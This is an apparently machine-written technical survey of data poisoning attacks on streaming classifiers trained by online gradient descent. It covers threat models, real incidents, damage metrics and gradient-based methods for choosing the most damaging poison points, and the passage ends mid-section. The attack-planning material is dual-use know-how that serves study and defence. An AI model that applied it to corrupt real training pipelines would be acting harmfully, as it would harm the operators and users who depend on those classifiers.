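# Data poisoning attacks on online gradient descent and streaming classifiers

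## How a classifier learns from a stream and how it can be poisoned

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate messages or malicious and harmless files. Many classifiers learn once from a fixed set of labelled examples and then run unchanged. A streaming classifier, also called an online classifier, keeps learning while it runs. Each new labelled example or small batch changes the model slightly. Operators choose this design when they have too much data to store or when what they want to detect keeps changing.

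Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the examples a classifier learns from. An attacker can often poison a stream by sending examples through the ordinary channel, without breaking into anything. Each example the attacker changes or inserts is called a poison point.

The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Most later work assumed a fixed training set. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) began the systematic study of the streaming case. Research on poisoning of automated online pipelines is still sparse, according to *Online AutoML* (2026), which tests streaming classifiers for traffic from internet-connected devices.

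### The online gradient descent update

Most of the theory concerns linear classifiers. A linear classifier receives each input as a list of d numbers, x, called features. In a spam filter, a feature might be how often a certain word occurs. The model is a list of d weights, w. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x. It predicts the label +1 (say, spam) if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

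To learn, the program needs a measure of how badly the current weights treat an example with true label y. The usual choice is the logistic loss:

ℓ(w, (x, y)) = log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

The product y w·x is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and grows almost in proportion to the score for a confident wrong one. Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is −y x / (1 + exp(y w·x)). The factor 1 / (1 + exp(y w·x)) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so it lies between 0 and 1. The size of a poison point's features therefore limits how hard it can push the model, however wrong its label is.

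Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets its strength. Its gradient is λw, so it pulls every weight towards zero.

Online gradient descent takes one small step against the combined gradient for each example as it arrives:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ (∇ℓ(wₜ, (xₜ, yₜ)) + λwₜ)

Here ηₜ is the step size at time t. The method comes from *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003), which treats the more general problem of repeatedly choosing a point and seeing the cost only afterwards.

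A numerical example shows the size of a single update. Suppose a spam filter has two features and weights w = (1, −1), with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.4. A spam message arrives with features x = (1, 0.5) and label +1.

- The score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the prediction is right, with a loss of 0.474.
- The model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.378, so the gradient of the loss is (−0.378, −0.189).
- The regulariser contributes 0.4 × (1, −1) = (0.4, −0.4), and the sum is (0.022, −0.589).
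- The new weights are (0.998, −0.941), and the same message would now score 0.527.

If the attacker flips the label to −1, the loss becomes 0.974 and its gradient becomes (0.622, 0.311). The weights move to (0.898, −0.991), and the message scores 0.402. The weights of the clean and poisoned models differ by (0.1, 0.05), which is exactly ηx. With the logistic loss, a flipped label shifts the next model's weights by ηx whatever the current weights are, because the probabilities of the two labels add up to one.

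### Three step-size schedules

A step-size schedule is the rule that sets the step size at each time t. Three schedules recur in this literature: a constant η₀, a slow decay η₀/√t, and a fast decay η₀/(λt). Wang and Chaudhuri tested all three with λ = 0.4 on streams of T = 400 examples. They picked η₀ so that the learner reached more than 90% accuracy on clean data. For three of their four data sets, η₀ was 0.005 for the constant schedule and 0.1 for the two decaying schedules. Those settings give the following step sizes.

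| Example number t | Constant | Slow decay (1/√t) | Fast decay (1/t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0006 |

Under fast decay, the first step size is 400 times the last. The step size falls to that of the constant schedule by example 50 and keeps shrinking.

Theory supports shrinking the steps over time. Theorists judge an online learner by its regret, which is its total loss over the stream minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. For convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no false minima), steps proportional to 1/√t keep the regret from growing faster than √T. If every loss also curves upwards by at least a fixed amount, as L2 regularisation ensures, suitable 1/t steps reduce the growth to log T. Neither guarantee protects against poisoning, because the stream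 used to choose the best model in hindsight includes the poison points. A learner can therefore have very low regret and still end up where the attacker wanted it.

The documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.SGDClassifier*, a common Python implementation, lists all these options: a constant rate, a rate that divides η₀ by a power of t, and a rate of 1/(α(t + t₀)), where α is the regularisation strength and a heuristic sets t₀. The default is the last of these, a 1/t schedule in which t₀ makes the first steps smaller.

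### Why the order of examples matters

Ordinary offline training minimises the sum of the losses on all the examples, plus the regulariser, and this total does not depend on the order of the examples. With a convex loss and L2 regularisation, it also has a single minimum, so training to convergence gives the same weights whatever the starting point or the order of the data. An attacker can choose what to change in the data set, but the position of the changes makes no difference to the result.

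Online gradient descent uses each example only once. An example's effect therefore depends on the weights and step size when it arrives, and on how many later updates could reduce that effect.

A stream of two messages is enough to show this. Suppose a learner with weights (1, −1) and the fast-decay schedule receives the message from the worked example twice, once with label +1 and once with label −1. The first step size is 0.25 and the second is 0.125. The message's final score is 0.44 if the +1 copy comes first and 0.31 if the −1 copy does. Offline training on the same pair would give weights of zero in either order, because the sum of the two losses is smallest at a score of zero and the regulariser is smallest at zero weights.

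So the attacker of a stream must also choose when to act. The best moment depends on the schedule and on whether the attacker cares about only the final model or every model along the way. The contrast with offline training holds only for training to convergence on a fixed convex problem. A neural network has no single lowest point, and the order of its training data can matter offline as well.

### Poisoning, evasion and kinds of damage

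Poisoning changes what a classifier learns, whereas an evasion attack leaves the model alone and disguises an input, as when a spammer pads a message with the names of reputable sites. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for cleaning poisoned training sets, notes that poisoning, unlike evasion, alters the model and so can affect its behaviour long after the attack.

Poisoning is usually distinguished from evasion by phase, with poisoning at training time and evasion at deployment. A streaming classifier keeps training while it is deployed, so a single input can be both. A spam message that slips past the filter is an evasion, and if the filter then trains on it as legitimate mail, it is also a poison point. For streams, it is safer to distinguish the two by whether the attacker is relying on a wrong answer to the current input or on a change in the answers to later ones.

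Poisoning attacks also differ in the damage they are meant to cause. An availability attack is meant to make the classifier useless by lowering its overall accuracy. A targeted attack is meant to change the classifier's output for a few chosen inputs, such as one company's messages. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training examples and later adds the same pattern to inputs that the model should misclassify. NIST notes that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data. Damage to overall accuracy is the easiest to notice because it shows up in the error rates that operators already watch. A targeted attack may barely change those rates, so stable accuracy is weak evidence that a poisoning attack failed unless the attack was meant to lower accuracy.

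Attacks also differ in what the attacker can alter. Label-flipping attacks change only an example's label, while clean-label attacks change only its features. *SAGE* describes clean-label attacks as stealthier because each example still matches its label when someone inspects it. They suit settings where someone else assigns the labels. In NIST's malware example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-sharing platform, but antivirus signatures or another outside process determines its label.

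### Systems that learn from outsiders

Spam filters are the oldest large-scale example of classifiers that learn from a stream. In *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Google's email defences, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen describe a system that scores each sender partly from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". They call it a simple form of online learning, and argue that it has to be online because a phishing campaign can change its sources and content by the hour. They also explain that the training data can be wrong even without an attacker, because users label only the filter's mistakes and many never label anything. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, careless sampling could put most of it into the training data as legitimate mail. Few people check their spam folder for good messages, so there are few honest "Not Spam" clicks to outweigh false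 ones.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless. The attacker sends spam stuffed with words that occur in legitimate mail, so the filter learns to block mail its users want.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), written from inside Google's anti-abuse work, reports a more direct attack by real spammers, in which advanced groups regularly mark huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter. There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. At the time, Gmail combined a large linear classifier with a deep network, a reputation system and other techniques. The report is good evidence that attackers try this at scale but weak evidence about how well it works, because it gives no figure for how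 far any of these components moved. Bursztein also advises operators to compare each newly trained classifier with its predecessor before launch. That advice suits a model that engineers retrain and release in versions, rather than one that updates after every example.

Microsoft customers suffered actual damage on 7 March 2013, when the company's antivirus products began to flag three harmless programs as malicious. Jia and Batchelder (2013), both of Microsoft, identify the programs in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* as a Brother printer installer, an Epson portal service and a file utility, and put the number of affected customers in the hundreds of thousands. The company corrected the errors within eight hours.

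The cause was poisoned files that had arrived the day before. The attacker had taken clean files, inserted fragments of antivirus vendors' detection patterns, and submitted them through the anonymity network Tor to VirusTotal, a service through which antivirus companies share samples. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, count about 300 such files, none of which anyone had seen in real use. Microsoft's automation treated the fragments as signs of disguised malware and wrote a signature that matched the clean code around them. Other vendors passed the samples on, and a partner that had copied Microsoft's signature flagged clean files too. The system generated signatures and did not run gradient descent, so the count of 300 can't be used to estimate how many poison points a linear classifier can withstand. However, any learner fed from a shared pool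 of samples is open to attack by the same route.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records a later use of this route. In 2020, someone used a code-mutation tool to produce many variants of one ransomware family and submitted them to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. Some of the variants could not run but still received the family's label.

Web firewalls that learn from live traffic are a current example. Such a firewall learns from a website's incoming requests what values are normal for each form field, then blocks requests with other values. *WAPP* (2026), which proposes a safer way to learn these rules, lists FortiWeb and firewalls from F5, Imperva and Broadcom as commercial products that build policies from traffic. Most of them require a minimum amount of evidence before they enforce or rely on the learned rules.

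The *WAPP* experiments measured the effect of poisoning without such filtering. The researchers fed a learner 990 honest requests, plus malicious ones that looked like successful, unflagged traffic. They then checked how many attacks the resulting rules admitted and how many of the rules admitted at least one. On the username field of a test application, the policy fell into the paper's "Degraded" band at 0.2% poisoned traffic (about two malicious requests) and its "Broken" band at 0.5% (about five). On a free-text field, the rules admitted attacks even without poisoning.

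These thresholds are far below the 1% that sufficed against SpamBayes, but the figures measure different things. The firewall learns a list of what to allow, and one accepted attack can widen that list permanently. In online gradient descent, each example moves the weights by a bounded amount, and later clean examples counteract the poisoned ones.

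## Stating what the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and may change. In a stream, each of these depends on time, so a threat model for a streaming classifier involves more choices than one for offline training. Researchers have made different choices and have sometimes used the same name for different attackers.

### The last model or all of them

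Let f(w) be the damage when the learner's model is w. A common choice is the share of inputs that w misclassifies. Wang and Chaudhuri built two objectives from it:

- Semi-online: maximise f(w_T), the damage to the model left at the end of the stream.
- Fully-online: maximise Σ f(wₜ), the damage summed over every model from t = 1 to T.

The semi-online objective suits a classifier that an operator trains in one pass over a stream and then deploys unchanged. The fully-online objective suits a classifier that people use while it learns, such as a financial tool that predicts price changes.

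The two objectives can rank attacks in opposite orders. Suppose a stream produces 100 models, each of which would misclassify 5% of inputs without an attack. One attack raises the error to 50%, but only for the last five models. Its semi-online score is 50%, while its average error over the stream is 7.25%. Another attack holds the error at 20% for the first 90 models, after which the error returns to 5%. Its semi-online score is 5%, the same as with no attack, but its average error is 18.5%.

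There are other ways to weight damage over time. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, multiply the damage at time t by 0.99ᵗ, so damage at step 300 counts for about 5% of what it would at the start. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, average the damage over an endless stream, so damage that eventually fades counts for nothing.

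The function f can measure something other than the error rate. If the attacker has a target model in mind, f can increase as the learned model gets closer to it. For a backdoor or a targeted attack, f can measure how well the model gives the attacker's preferred answer on a few chosen inputs. Some streaming learners include a drift detector, which triggers a change of model when the data seem to have changed. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attackers who target the detector, either by setting off a false alarm while the data are stable or by interfering with the learner's response to a real change.

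### What the attacker knows

NIST sorts attackers by their knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, though they may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between.

An attacker on a stream may or may not know examples that have not yet arrived. Zhang and colleagues call an attacker who knows them "clairvoyant". Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker is clairvoyant and also knows the learning algorithm, its settings and any defence. Zhang and colleagues study an attacker who knows the starting model, the update rule and all the examples so far, and can therefore compute the current model, but does not know future examples or the distribution that generates them. The attacks in *Online AutoML* require no knowledge of the model because they flip labels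 at random or add random noise.

Assuming that the attacker knows the current model is often reasonable. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that flags network traffic too far from the average of past traffic. The paper points out that an attacker who can watch the same traffic can build nearly the same model. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model, the server sends them the current model. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites this as a reason to assume white-box access.

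It is harder to justify assuming that real attackers are clairvoyant, meaning that they know the whole stream in advance. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, call this assumption unrealistic but use it as a benchmark for attackers with less information. It also simplifies the computation, because the attacker can plan every change ahead of time, as in an offline problem.

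A clairvoyant attack may do more damage than a real attacker could. If it does little damage, the result is reassuring only when the attack was close to the best possible. It may not have been, because the search for poison points can get stuck on a poor solution.

### What the attacker may change

Kloft and Laskov distinguish "write" permission, which lets an attacker alter existing training data, from "append" permission, which only lets them send new data. Wang and Chaudhuri give their attacker write permission for any K examples in the stream. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019), attackers insert examples instead.

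Replacing examples and inserting them affect the learner differently. If the attacker replaces 40 examples in a stream of 400, the learner gets 360 clean examples and the poisoned share is 10%. If the attacker inserts 40 instead, the learner still gets all 400 clean examples and the poisoned share is 9.1%. With a shrinking step size, though, each inserted example also takes up a time step, so all later clean examples have slightly less effect.

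An attacker may also be unable to choose when to poison the stream. In one version of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's threat model, the attacker can insert examples only at preset times, as when a compromised data source delivers on a schedule. Bose and colleagues assume that each arriving example is poisoned with a fixed probability ε, which models a small fraction of malicious users in a large population. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples is random and averages 100.

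Some threat models have no budget K. Zhang and colleagues' model lets the attacker alter every example but penalizes each change according to its size. Margiotta and colleagues also penalize each change, but let the attacker alter only labels. In both models, the number of poisoned examples is a poor measure of the attack's strength, since the attacker might alter all of them slightly.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider how the attacker's power grows with the length of the stream. Their learner trains on a sequence of T data sets, called tasks, of which K are poisoned. An attack is "frequent" if K grows in proportion to T and "infrequent" if K stays below a fixed number. They also ask whether the size limit on each attack grows as fast as T, and whether the poison shifts the average of the data or only adds noise around it.

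They prove that, for some problems, no method in the regularised family they study can guarantee convergence against frequent attacks that either shift the data or add noise of unbounded size. Poisoning one task in every thousand would count as frequent. An experiment on a single short stream can't distinguish a fixed budget from a growing one.

### Why the learner has to limit its inputs

The feasible set consists of the examples that pass the learner's input checks. Without such a limit, the attacker's problem is trivial, because a poison point with large enough features can move the weights any distance in one step.

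Suppose the spam filter has weights (1, −1), with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.4. The attacker sends a message with features (−19.6, 19.6) and label +1. The model gives this label a probability close to zero, so the loss term adds the full ηx, which is (−1.96, 1.96), to the weights. The regulariser shrinks the old weights to (0.96, −0.96). The new weights are therefore (−1, 1), and the filter now gives every message the opposite label.

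If the learner accepts only features between −1 and 1, the largest poison point in the same direction is (−1, 1). The attacker then needs twelve copies in a row to reverse the signs of the weights. With further copies, the weights level off near (−0.59, 0.59), where the regulariser cancels the effect of each new copy.

Wang and Chaudhuri used these limits, with each of the d features between −1 and 1. In their test on handwritten digits, reduced to 50 features, they used a constant step size of 0.005. A single example could therefore move the weights by at most 0.005 × √50, or about 0.035. Their learner moves an out-of-range example to the nearest allowed point, whereas the learner in Wang and colleagues' paper discards it. The choice matters little to an attacker who knows the limits, but discarding also removes any clean examples that fall outside them.

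A feasible set can also restrict labels, for example by accepting only the label a human annotator would give. This does not always weaken the attacker. The logistic update depends on x and y only through their product, so (x, y) and (−x, −y) move the model in the same way. If the allowed features are symmetric around zero, an attacker who controls all of an example's features but not its label can therefore do as much as one who controls both. This does not hold for features such as word counts, which cannot be negative.

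### Two meanings of "fully-online"

In Wang and Chaudhuri's 2018 paper, the semi-online and fully-online attackers both see the whole stream and may change any K examples. They differ only in their objectives, so the finding that the semi-online setting was easier to attack reflects that difference.

Wang and colleagues kept the names "semi-online" and "fully-online" in 2019 but changed the fully-online attacker in three ways. This attacker knows only the stream so far, can insert poison only at preset times, and counts only losses on clean examples. The objective is to maximise the sum of ℓ(wₜ, (xₜ, yₜ)) over all t outside I, the set of preset times. Their semi-online attacker still sees the whole stream and may insert up to K examples anywhere.

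Scoring the learner only on clean examples avoids counting correct predictions as errors. If 100 of 1,000 examples carry false labels and the learner predicts the true label every time, scoring the whole stream would give a 10% error rate even though the attack had done no harm.

The budgets in the 2019 experiments also differ. The semi-online attacker added 80 examples for a breast cancer data set, 100 for each of two image data sets and 200 for film reviews. The fully-online attacker supplied 10% of the stream, or 40 examples for the breast cancer data and 100 for each of the others. A gap between the two sets of results could therefore come from the objective, the attacker's knowledge, the timing or the budget. The terms "semi-online" and "fully-online" are clearer if they describe only the objective, with knowledge, timing and budget stated separately.

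| Work | Damage | Knowledge | Changes allowed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kloft and Laskov | Shift in a detector's average | Current model and training data | Adding points | Points must look normal; in some analyses, a fixed share of traffic |
| Wang and Chaudhuri | Error of the final model, or summed over all models | Whole stream and learner | Changing examples anywhere | K examples, features from −1 to 1 |
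| Wang and colleagues, semi-online | Final model's closeness to a target | Whole stream and learner | Inserting examples anywhere | K examples that pass a filter |
| Wang and colleagues, fully-online | Loss on clean examples along the stream | Past stream and learner | Inserting examples at preset times | K examples that pass a filter |
| Zhang and colleagues | Discounted sum of distance from a target and cost of changes | Past stream; update rule for one of two methods | Altering any example | A cost for each change |
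| Pang and colleagues | Accuracy lost in one update | Current model and the final batch | Altering images or, in federated learning, model updates | Size of each alteration |
| Margiotta and colleagues | Distance from a target, plus cost of changes | From past data only to the whole stream | Altering labels | A cost for each change |
| Bose and colleagues | Average loss over an endless stream | Everything so far | Replacing examples at random times | Probability ε and a feasible set |
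| Hu and Duan | Excess loss over all tasks | Current model and task | Altering whole tasks | K tasks and a size limit for each |
| *Online AutoML* | Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 | None needed | Random label flips or noise | Share of training data, up to 100% |

### What each measure of damage hides

The final model's error on a separate test set is easy to understand, but it doesn't show what happened earlier in the stream and may not reveal whether the classifier learned anything. In *Online AutoML*, a streaming decision tree had 94.2% accuracy and 88.8% precision both on clean data and with 40% of the training labels flipped. A classifier that always predicts the most common label would get the same figures if that label made up 94.2% of the test data, so the unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the tree resisted poisoning.

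Error over the stream includes both the damage an attack does along the way and the mistakes of ordinary learning. Comparing it with the same learner's error on the clean stream is essential, especially when the learner starts from zero weights. Two examples from Wang and colleagues show that the difficulty of the task also matters. Both use the same learner and the same limit on input size, and both let the attacker insert one poison point for every ten clean examples.

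In the easy task, the input is either 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. One clean example is enough to learn the task, and the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. The hard task has 10,000 features, and each clean example carries information about only one of them. In this task, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples with probability above 0.99. An error rate measured on one task therefore does not reliably predict the error rate on another, even with the same learner and defence.

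Pang and colleagues measure the accuracy lost in a single update because, they argue, operators often monitor accuracy and would stop training if it fell gradually, but cannot react within one step. In one simulation of federated learning, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set fell from 82.09% to 27.66% in one update, after a long preparatory phase of poisoning. The drops were much smaller in their simulation of ordinary online learning.

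The one-update measure leaves out damage from the preparation. In one of the online-learning tests, accuracy slipped from 83.38% to 80.90% during the preparation and then fell to 76.94% in the final update, so the measure counts only about 4 of the 6.4 points lost. The measure also doesn't show how quickly later clean data would repair the model.

Cosine similarity measures whether two sets of weights point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. Wang and colleagues used it to compare the final model with a target that was the exact reverse of the clean model. A value near −1 meant the attack had achieved almost nothing, and a value near 1 meant it had succeeded. The measure depends on the choice of target, so an attack that ruins the classifier in some other way can get a low value.

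Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the weights. In the spam filter example with limited features, eleven copies of the poison point shrink the weights from (1, −1) to about (0.012, −0.012) without changing their direction, so cosine similarity and test accuracy stay the same. The twelfth copy then reverses every prediction. The distance between the weights and the target would show the attack's steady progress, as would the logistic loss, because the filter's predictions become less confident with each copy.

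Margiotta and colleagues derived a similar jump for a linear learner that trains on very large batches. If C is the attacker's penalty for altering labels, the model settles at a fraction 1/(1 + C) of the way from the clean model to the target. When the target is the exact reverse of the clean model, accuracy is perfect for any C above 1 and zero for any C below it. Lowering C from 1.1 to 0.9 therefore takes accuracy from perfect to zero, although the model only shifts from 48% to 53% of the way to the target.

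Kloft and Laskov also measured how many poison points an attacker needs to shift the model by a given amount. If their detector keeps all past traffic, this number grows exponentially with the shift, a result they credit to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph. If it keeps only a fixed number of recent points, the number grows in proportion to the shift. Measuring the attacker's effort is useful for judging whether an attack is feasible, but it requires a clear definition of success.

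### How to count the poison

A percentage of poisoned data depends on what counts as the total. In the test that ended at 27.66% accuracy, Pang and colleagues first trained the network on clean data for 40 epochs, or passes through the training set. The preparatory poisoning then lasted two epochs. Even if the attacker poisons every example in those two epochs, the share of all data fed to the model is

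100% × 2 / (40 + 2) ≈ 4.76%

The same attack can thus be described as poisoning 100% of the recent data or less than 5% of all the data. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one makes the attack sound much easier than it is. An attacker who controls 5% of a live stream could not carry it out, because the attack requires control of every example for 1,000 consecutive updates. Lengthening the clean phase to 100 epochs would cut the smaller figure to 1.96% without making the attacker's task easier.

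The problem also affects linear classifiers. Wang and Chaudhuri set the starting weights by training on a separate clean set as large as the stream. An attacker who changes 40 of the 400 examples in the stream poisons 10% of it, but only 5% of all the examples the learner uses.

Words such as "mild" are also unreliable. *Online AutoML* calls an attack on 40% of the training data mild, although 1% was enough against SpamBayes. Hu and Duan's figure is the share of tasks poisoned, which differs from the share of examples poisoned because a task may contain any number of examples. To compare two attacks, a reader needs the number of poison points, the length of the live stream, the amount of clean training beforehand and the largest share of any one batch that the attacker controlled.

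## Computing the effect of one changed example and searching for the worst changes

Once the attacker's goal and budget are set, planning an attack is an optimisation problem. The semi-online attacker in Wang and Chaudhuri looks for a stream that maximises F(w_T), the damage to the final model, where w_T is the model the learner's updates produce from that stream. The stream may differ from the clean one in at most K examples, and the changed examples must lie in the feasible set.

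The attacker has to decide which examples to change and what to change them to. A gradient can guide how to change an example, because it gives the direction in which a small change raises the damage fastest. Choosing which examples to change requires a search. The examples are numbered from 0 to T − 1, so example i updates the weights from wᵢ to wᵢ₊₁.

### Why offline methods do not carry over

The attacker can use a shortcut against an offline learner. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used it in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* to attack support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. Mei and Zhu (2015) extended it in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* to a broad family of learners that includes logistic regression.

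The shortcut relies on the fact that an offline learner returns the weights with the lowest total loss. At that minimum the gradient is zero, so for regularised logistic regression the weights satisfy

Σᵢ ∇ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λw = 0

This is an optimality condition. The general version, which also covers learners with constraints, goes by the name of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. If the attacker changes one example slightly, the minimum must move so that the equation still holds. Differentiating the equation shows how far:

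∂w/∂xᵢ = −H⁻¹Cᵢ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss with respect to the weights, and Cᵢ is the rate at which the gradient changes with xᵢ. The attacker needs to know only the final weights, because the formula does not include the starting weights, the step sizes or the order of the examples.

The shortcut works well offline. Biggio and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits. In their example runs, a single optimised poison point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mei and Zhu made a spam filter ignore the word "credit" by altering its training emails. Their attack scored 232 on their measure of total alteration, compared with 390 for setting the word's frequency to zero in every email.

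Online gradient descent has no such equation, because its final weights are the starting weights plus T updates and generally do not minimise the loss on the stream. A short stream shows the difference. Suppose a learner has one feature, a step size of 0.5, no regulariser and a starting weight of 1. It receives the example (1, +1) three times, and the attacker may flip one label.

| Flipped label | Final weight, online | Weight with the lowest total loss |
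|---|---|---|
| None | 1.367 | None exists |
| First | 0.962 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.916 | 0.693 |
| Third | 0.867 | 0.693 |

On the clean stream, the total loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so no finite weight satisfies the optimality condition. If the attacker flips one label, a minimum exists, but it is the same for every choice of label. The offline formula therefore cannot show that the third position is the most damaging.

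In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) describe the same limit for training in general and call the shortcut implicit differentiation. It gives accurate gradients when training minimises a strongly convex loss, but is not guaranteed to be correct for other learners. It also cannot measure the effect of the learning rate, because the learning rate does not appear in the loss. The alternative, explicit differentiation, follows training step by step.

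### The gradient of a later model with respect to an earlier example

Let pₛ = 1 / (1 + exp(yₛ wₛ·xₛ)) be the probability that the current model gives to the wrong label of example s. The update from the first section then becomes

wₛ₊₁ = (1 − ηₛλ)wₛ + ηₛyₛpₛxₛ

A changed example affects the final model in two stages. It first alters the weights that come directly out of its own update. Every later update then carries that alteration forward, usually shrinking it. The chain rule multiplies the rates of change for all these steps:

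∂F(w_T)/∂xᵢ = ∂F/∂w_T · ∂w_T/∂w_T₋₁ · … · ∂wᵢ₊₂/∂wᵢ₊₁ · ∂wᵢ₊₁/∂xᵢ

Differentiating the update with respect to the features gives the last factor:

Bᵢ = ∂wᵢ₊₁/∂xᵢ = ηᵢ(yᵢpᵢI − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢwᵢᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix. The term yᵢpᵢI is the direct effect of changing the features, which changes the direction of the weight update. The other term arises because new features also change the example's score, and so the size of the update.

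Differentiating with respect to the old weights gives the factors in the middle:

Jₛ = ∂wₛ₊₁/∂wₛ = (1 − ηₛλ)I − ηₛpₛ(1 − pₛ)xₛxₛᵀ

The regulariser shrinks a displacement of the weights equally in all directions, while the example shrinks only the part along its own feature vector. The example shrinks that part most when the model assigns both labels equal probability, because pₛ(1 − pₛ) then reaches its maximum of 0.25.

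Wang and Chaudhuri print 2λ instead of λ in this formula. Their stated regulariser, (λ/2)‖w‖², has the gradient λw, so λ is correct. With λ = 0.4 and a constant step size of 0.005, the regulariser alone leaves 45% of a displacement after 400 updates. Code that uses the printed 2λ would give 20%, understating the effect of the earliest examples by more than half.

### The backward recurrence

Computing the chain separately for each example would repeat most of the work, because the chains for examples i and i + 1 share nearly all their factors. Wang and Chaudhuri avoid this by starting at the end of the stream. Let gₛ be the gradient of the damage with respect to the weights wₛ, written as a row of d numbers. The calculation has three steps:

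1. Run the learner over the whole stream and store every weight vector.
2. Compute g_T, the gradient of the damage with respect to the final weights.
3. Go backwards from example T − 1 to example 0. At each example i, compute ∂F/∂xᵢ = gᵢ₊₁Bᵢ, then compute gᵢ = gᵢ₊₁Jᵢ for use at the example before it.

In the three-example stream, J₁ = 0.908 and J₂ = 0.914. Flipping the first label lowers the next weight by exactly 0.5, so the recurrence predicts that the final weight will fall by 0.5 × 0.908 × 0.914 = 0.415. The actual fall is 0.405. For the second label, the predicted fall is 0.457 and the actual fall is 0.451. No update follows the third example, so flipping its label lowers the final weight by exactly 0.5.

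The predictions are slightly too high because the recurrence uses the weights of the clean stream. The flipped label moves the weights closer to zero, where predictions are less confident and later examples correct the model faster. A gradient describes only small changes, so an attacker who makes a large change must rerun the learner and recompute the gradients.

Each backward step multiplies a row of d numbers by a d × d matrix, which takes about d² operations, so the whole pass takes O(Td²) time. With 400 examples and 50 features, that is about one million operations, compared with about 200 million for computing each chain from scratch.

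For logistic regression the cost can be lower still. The matrix Jₛ is a multiple of the identity minus a multiple of xₛxₛᵀ, so

gₛ₊₁Jₛ = (1 − ηₛλ)gₛ₊₁ − ηₛpₛ(1 − pₛ)(gₛ₊₁·xₛ)xₛᵀ

The right-hand side needs only a dot product and a few operations on vectors of length d. The same rearrangement works for Bᵢ. The backward pass then takes time proportional to Td, which makes it much faster for images with 784 pixels.

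The recurrence also works for the fully-online objective, which sums the damage to multiple models. When the backward pass reaches a model wₛ included in the sum, the attacker adds the gradient of the damage at wₛ to gₛ and continues, so one pass covers the whole sum. However, the attacker must also measure the damage to every included model, and Wang and Chaudhuri reduced this work by including only every tenth one.

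### Memory and larger models

The backward pass needs the weights from every step, which is about 20,000 numbers for a linear classifier with 50 features and 400 examples. For a neural network, storage becomes the main obstacle. Engstrom and colleagues note that naive automatic differentiation through training would need terabytes even for a small digit classifier. Storing only the model at each step takes less space, but still too much for large models.

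The REPLAY method stores a few models and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. This works only if training is deterministic, so the method fixes the order of the data and every other random choice. For T training steps and a constant k that the user picks, the number of stored models grows as k log_k(T), and the method runs training 1 + log_k(T) times. REPLAY has computed exact gradients for models with billions of parameters over thousands of steps.

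They also used these gradients for poisoning. Their attack altered 1,000 of the 40,000 training images in a version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and cut the network's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same limits. That attack picks a bad model and then looks for poison that would make that model a minimum of the training loss, so it depends on an optimality condition.

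The comparison suggests that following the training steps can find much stronger poison, but it didn't test a streaming learner. The network was trained on shuffled data for 12 epochs, so the attacker could not exploit a fixed position in a stream. Engstrom and colleagues also had to modify the network because gradients through ordinary training were often infinite or useless. When they trained an unmodified network on the same poisoned images, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

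### Why maximising the loss can stall

The error rate is a poor objective for a gradient search because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no predictions, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Wang and Chaudhuri follow common practice and replace the error rate with the logistic loss, which changes smoothly. They measure this loss on 200 validation examples that the attacker holds, since the attacker does not know the true distribution of the data.

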